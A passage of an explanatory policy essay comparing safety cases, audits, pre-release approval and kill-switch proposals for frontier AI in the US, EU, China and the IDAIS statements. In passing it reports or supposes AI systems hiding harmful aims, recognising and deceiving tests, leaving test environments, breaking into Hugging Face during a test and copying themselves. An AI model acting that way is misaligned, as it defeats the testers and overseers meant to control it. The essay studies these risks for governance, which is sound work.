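Competition makes the standard harder to meet. A convincing safety case for a very powerful model would have to show that the model has no hidden harmful aims, that government-backed thieves could not steal it, and that the company's own staff could not use it to seize power. This could take years of research, while rivals release new models every few months. A company that paused development alone to finish this research would probably fall behind the leading developers.

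Even a careful company might decide not to stop. Its managers could reason that the world is safer with their company in the lead than with a more reckless one, and that they can use their own imperfectly tested model to study the dangers. Managers at several companies could believe this at once. Voluntary safety cases are therefore likely to be weakest for the most powerful models, unless a government makes every serious competitor meet the same standard.

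Companies may also produce safety cases that merely look convincing. Critics in other industries have complained that safety cases give false assurance because good ones are very hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge this criticism and the lack of empirical evidence that the method works, though most practitioners consider it effective.

### The case for trying anyway

Supporters reply that a safety case is useful even when it falls short, because once a developer writes down its assumptions, other people can challenge them and see what changes if one fails. Anthropic's experience gives this some support. The company lowered its confidence after the cybersecurity incidents, and an outside critic could point to the missing estimate because Anthropic had published so much related material. But a safety case can improve a release decision only if the people making the decision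 are willing to withhold the model. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 after changing the rating, so exposing a weakness was not enough by itself to delay a release.

Other researchers want proofs instead of judgements. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), whose authors include Bengio and Russell, proposes mathematical guarantees that a system meets a safety requirement. Such a proof needs a mathematical description of the world the system acts in, a precise definition of the outcomes to avoid, and a way to check that the system's behaviour never leads to them. A sound proof would cover situations that no tester thought of, and would hold even if the model could recognise a test.

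AI has recently made proving things much easier. Mythos 5.2 and its sister model helped put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check, which took 30 hours according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Deciding what to prove is harder. Fermat's theorem has an exact statement, but nobody has an exact definition of "unduly" increasing one's power or a complete mathematical description of the people a model might persuade. Proofs therefore look more promising for narrow claims, such as that a particular program can't send a model's files outside a secure computer, than for the safety of a chatbot with millions of users.

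### Evidence that could change minds

The dispute over awareness of testing is the easiest to investigate. Researchers could run the same dangerous scenarios with a model's awareness of testing turned down, left alone and turned up, as in the experiments Hobbhahn described, and report how often it misbehaved in each condition. If the rates were nearly the same, tests that found no misbehaviour would deserve more trust. Outside evaluators can do this properly only if developers let them examine a model's internals. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators now need this access to test for behaviour such as deception.

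Researchers could test safety cases in a blind trial. One team would train several models and secretly give some of them a harmful aim or a hidden ability. Other teams would then write and review a safety case for each model. If reviewers regularly approved the sabotaged models, the critics who warn of false assurance would be right. If reviewers caught nearly all of them, supporters would have evidence, currently lacking, that safety cases work, at least for flaws that people know how to plant.

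Developers could also replace their verbal ratings with probabilities and publish them before release. After enough releases, anyone could check whether incidents that developers had given a 1% chance happened about 1% of the time. This would work for fairly common failures, such as a model leaving its test environment, but not for the catastrophes the red lines are meant to prevent, because too many of them would have to happen before anyone could check the estimates.

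## Who should demand, check and refuse the evidence

Anthropic wrote the case for its own "low" risk rating, judged it good enough and released the model. The Venice signatories wanted to divide those jobs among several parties, but were firmer about some than others. They said developers "must" demonstrate to domestic authorities that their systems will not cross red lines, and states "should" require regular testing for dangerous capabilities and independent audits before deployment. They said only that states "could" require independent experts to approve the safety case of a model above the early-warning threshold.

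The signatories used their weakest verb, "could", for the strongest power, which is to reject the evidence and stop a release. If a country adopted everything except that power, developers would submit evidence and auditors would check it, but possibly nobody could act on a failure. The Beijing statement was firmer on this point, since IDAIS wanted registration to give governments "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models".

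If a state required approval, a developer would need it before "further training or deployment". The short summary inside the Venice statement mentions only deployment, as does the organisers' account, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*. Omitting training matters because a model can do harm before release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and a model that trained its own successor inside a laboratory would cross the Beijing replication line even if it were never released. But approving training is also harder to get right, because the experts would be judging a forecast of what the model will become, and they could halt research that has no product yet.

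### Watching models after release

Approval depends on what people know when they give it, so the Venice signatories also asked for monitoring. Interactions among many AI systems are especially hard to foresee. The 1,200 agents on the message board in the OpenAI incident could form 719,400 pairs, and no laboratory could test every pair, let alone every larger group.

The monitoring tools suggested in Venice would catch different problems. Continuous automated assessment could reveal that a model has begun to behave differently, perhaps after a change to the software around it. A central incident database could show that near misses at four companies had the same cause, which none of them could see alone. Reports on which hospitals or power companies rely on a model would let an authority estimate how much damage a failure could do.

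Those reports would also matter for the run-time checks that can shut a model down. Switching off a model that helps run a power grid could be more dangerous than leaving it on for another hour, and an authority needs to know that beforehand. Reporting and checking are much easier when a model runs on its developer's servers. If the weights are public, a user can run a copy with none of the checks, and perhaps nobody else will find out.

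American politicians have taken up parts of this. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from Representatives Lieu and Moran, would require the largest developers to be able to shut their systems down, and to report incidents and preserve forensic records (Office of Rep. Lieu). In October 2026 the White House's AI task force told one of its vice chairs to set up incident reporting (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). The Venice run-time checks go further than a kill switch because they would show the developer when to shut a system down.

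### Auditing companies and auditing countries

The IDAIS signatories asked for third parties to audit developers and for an international body to audit the rules that states impose on developers. The Venice signatories softened the link that the Beijing signatories had made between the international audit and access to world markets. The text Gardels printed refers to "eventual auditing" of national rules, and market access has become one example of an incentive that states could use later.

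Restricting market access puts strong pressure on a company that earns much of its money abroad, and gives that company a reason to want strict rules at home. It puts less pressure on a government that wants powerful AI for its armed forces or has a huge domestic market. It would also punish careful developers for their government's failings. The United States and China would both have to let outsiders grade their laws, a large concession for either.

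Audits of developers are further along. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's, and likened them to resident bank examiners. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced its own arrangement with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

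METR's access at Anthropic comes close to the Venice standard, which is enough access to verify a developer's claims. An agreed scope may fall short of that standard if it excludes the claim most in doubt. The Venice signatories wanted audits to provide transparency but did not discuss who could publish the results or what a company could remove from them. The two companies' arrangements are more specific on these points. Comparing METR to bank examiners is too generous, because examiners work for a regulator with power over the bank, while METR can describe a danger but can't stop a release.

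On 29 September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House that calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no legal duty, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December.

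Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies also have until 31 January to set minimum standards for their technical controls. An auditor could therefore start work a month before the standards exist.

### Approval before release

People who want governments to approve models before release argue that some mistakes can't be undone. A company can withdraw a model from its own servers but can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. If the developer has the burden of proof, someone outside the company must be able to reject its proof.

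In 2026 the United States gained something close to an approval system for advanced AI models without passing a law. An executive order of 2 June told agencies to build a framework for companies to voluntarily share their most advanced models before release, and disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing". The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* describes how, ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The public lost access to the models. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

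OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration approved a broad launch in July. Adam Conner argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article for the Center for American Progress, that these steps together amount to licensing, since other companies had seen what happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, reaches much the same conclusion.

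The government had thus used the power that Venice left optional, with little of the procedure meant to accompany it. The voluntary framework was reportedly finished in early August but remained secret. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear in October which models the framework covered. A developer can't prepare a safety case for a standard it hasn't seen, and outsiders can't tell whether the government has applied that standard fairly.

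Conner also worries about abuse. A president could hold back one company's model while approving a rival's in which his family had invested, or give one political party early access before an election. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic when it restricted the company's models. Conner accepts that the restriction may still have been legitimate, but part of the problem with secrecy is that the public has no way to know.

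Most of these critics do not object in principle to government power over releases. Conner wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), Olaizola Rosenblat argues that the June order set up the right structure but should have made it mandatory. The June events are better evidence against unwritten rules than against government approval of releases.

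Two proposals in Congress would put the rules into law, though neither has become law. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the verification. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal as well as external use. The Commerce Secretary could block a model, and officials could require limits on how fast capabilities grow. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the bills and judge SAFE the strongest.

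SAFE comes closest to the Venice idea of approval before further training, because its tests would begin while a model is still inside the company. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, while the emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately. For more than a year, the government could therefore stop a model but would not have the new evaluation system to help it decide when to do so.

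China has had a form of pre-release control for longer. Its 2023 interim measures on generative AI require a security assessment and an algorithm filing for public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people. The measures exempt systems that a developer has not offered to the public, so they don't cover the training stage that concerned the Venice signatories. Much of their purpose is also to control content, and a chatbot could meet the content requirements and still be able to copy itself.

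### Disclosure and company-run frameworks

California chose a lighter approach in SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier AI. Developers design their own risk management, publish it and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies can check their claims. As passed, the law required neither an independent audit nor approval before release. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, defends this approach as a way to avoid both locking in bad rules too early and acting too late. In the meantime, disclosure produces evidence for better rules and uses the companies' expertise.

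This is a good argument for collecting evidence, but a weaker one for leaving the release decision with the company. Anthropic's disclosures about Mythos 5.2 did not delay its release. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues want California to go further than SB 53 and strengthen its capacity for independent assessment. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. In November, California unveiled proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside laboratories, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *Policy can still work on short timelines*.

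Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must decide whether a model's risks are acceptable before they continue developing or deploying it, using risk tiers with safety margins. They must also submit a report on the model before release. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* also lists continuous monitoring among the safeguards. The code covers both points at which the Venice framework would allow approval, but the company makes the decision. Signing is voluntary, although the code is a way to comply with binding duties in the EU's AI Act. The act, as adopted in 2024, also gives an outside body, the European Commission, the power to restrict or withdraw a model after release.

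Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the closest bill in Congress to this approach. The July 2026 version required large developers to publish a safety framework, register and undergo an independent audit every year, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The November revision sets no binding federal safety standards but would let the government block dangerous models.

The July text defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The Beijing signatories left "serious financial losses" undefined. A legislature can at least choose a figure and answer to voters for it.

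### Blocking a model only on proof of danger

A draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would require the government to persuade a court before it could stop a model. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that officials would have to show an imminent catastrophic risk. The court could then halt the model for 45 days (Rijo, 2026, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*). The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said that wording was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it.

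The events of June are a reason to involve a court. A judge would make officials produce their evidence, and a president could not quietly punish a company he disliked. A court would also protect useful models from regulators who block anything unfamiliar because they expect more blame for a disaster than for a delay.

This standard reverses the burden of proof agreed in Beijing. Suppose experts think there is a one in ten chance that a model is deceiving its testers. A developer that couldn't lower that estimate would probably have to wait under an approval system. Under the draft bill, the model would go on sale because officials would struggle to prove that catastrophe was imminent. Hashim argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now.

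The choice between these systems depends mainly on whether it is worse to block a model wrongly or to release one wrongly. The June restrictions lasted less than three weeks, so a wrongful block can be corrected quickly, while a wrongful release may be impossible to correct. That favours requiring approval for models above the early-warning threshold, provided that the standards are public and a company can appeal. If a government won't accept those limits, the draft bill's court requirement looks much more attractive.

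The bills also differ from Venice in how they decide which models to cover. Anthropic's draft uses a computing threshold of 10^25 operations and a revenue test of $500 million, whereas the Venice signatories wanted thresholds based on what a model can do. Computing power and revenue are easier to measure, and companies know them early. But they are poor guides to danger if small models learn to copy themselves across household devices, as Anthropic's researchers fear. A sensible law could use computing power to decide which companies must run tests, then use the results to decide which need approval.

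Resemblances between these rules and the Venice framework don't show that one influenced the other, because legislators could have borrowed licences, audits and safety cases directly from other industries, which have long used them. Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow lines have a documented link to the IDAIS statements, but they are a testing scheme with no legal force.

### Whether states would accept one another's checks

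The Venice signatories wanted "mutual recognition and commensurability" between national frameworks. Under mutual recognition, a model approved in Britain, for example, could go on sale in Japan without a second full review. Commensurability means that the two countries' results can be compared, so that "high confidence" means the same thing in both.

Secrecy makes both difficult. Japan could hardly recognise an American approval without knowing what standard the model had met. One of the open questions Conner lists is whether the unpublished US framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The June order would presumably have shut out British government testers along with other foreign nationals. The Chatham House comment *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the American approach as volatile and says it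 undercuts global safety and governance.

Rivals such as the United States and China would need to check each other's claims without handing over valuable models. IDAIS calls for research into privacy-preserving methods that would let a state confirm a developer's test results and check that the safeguards described in a safety case are in place. Later methods might include software audit trails and mechanisms built into AI chips. The signatories point out that trusted verification has made international agreements possible before, despite political tension. Copies of a model are harder to count than missiles, however, because a copy can fit on a portable drive.

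The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asked governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The American, European and Chinese rules are not such an agreement, and none of them commits one power to accept another's assessment of a model. Washington and Beijing could more easily start by exchanging incident reports, which the Venice signatories included in the emergency agreements they proposed. Each could warn the other about a dangerous failure without revealing a model's weights or recognising the other's approvals.
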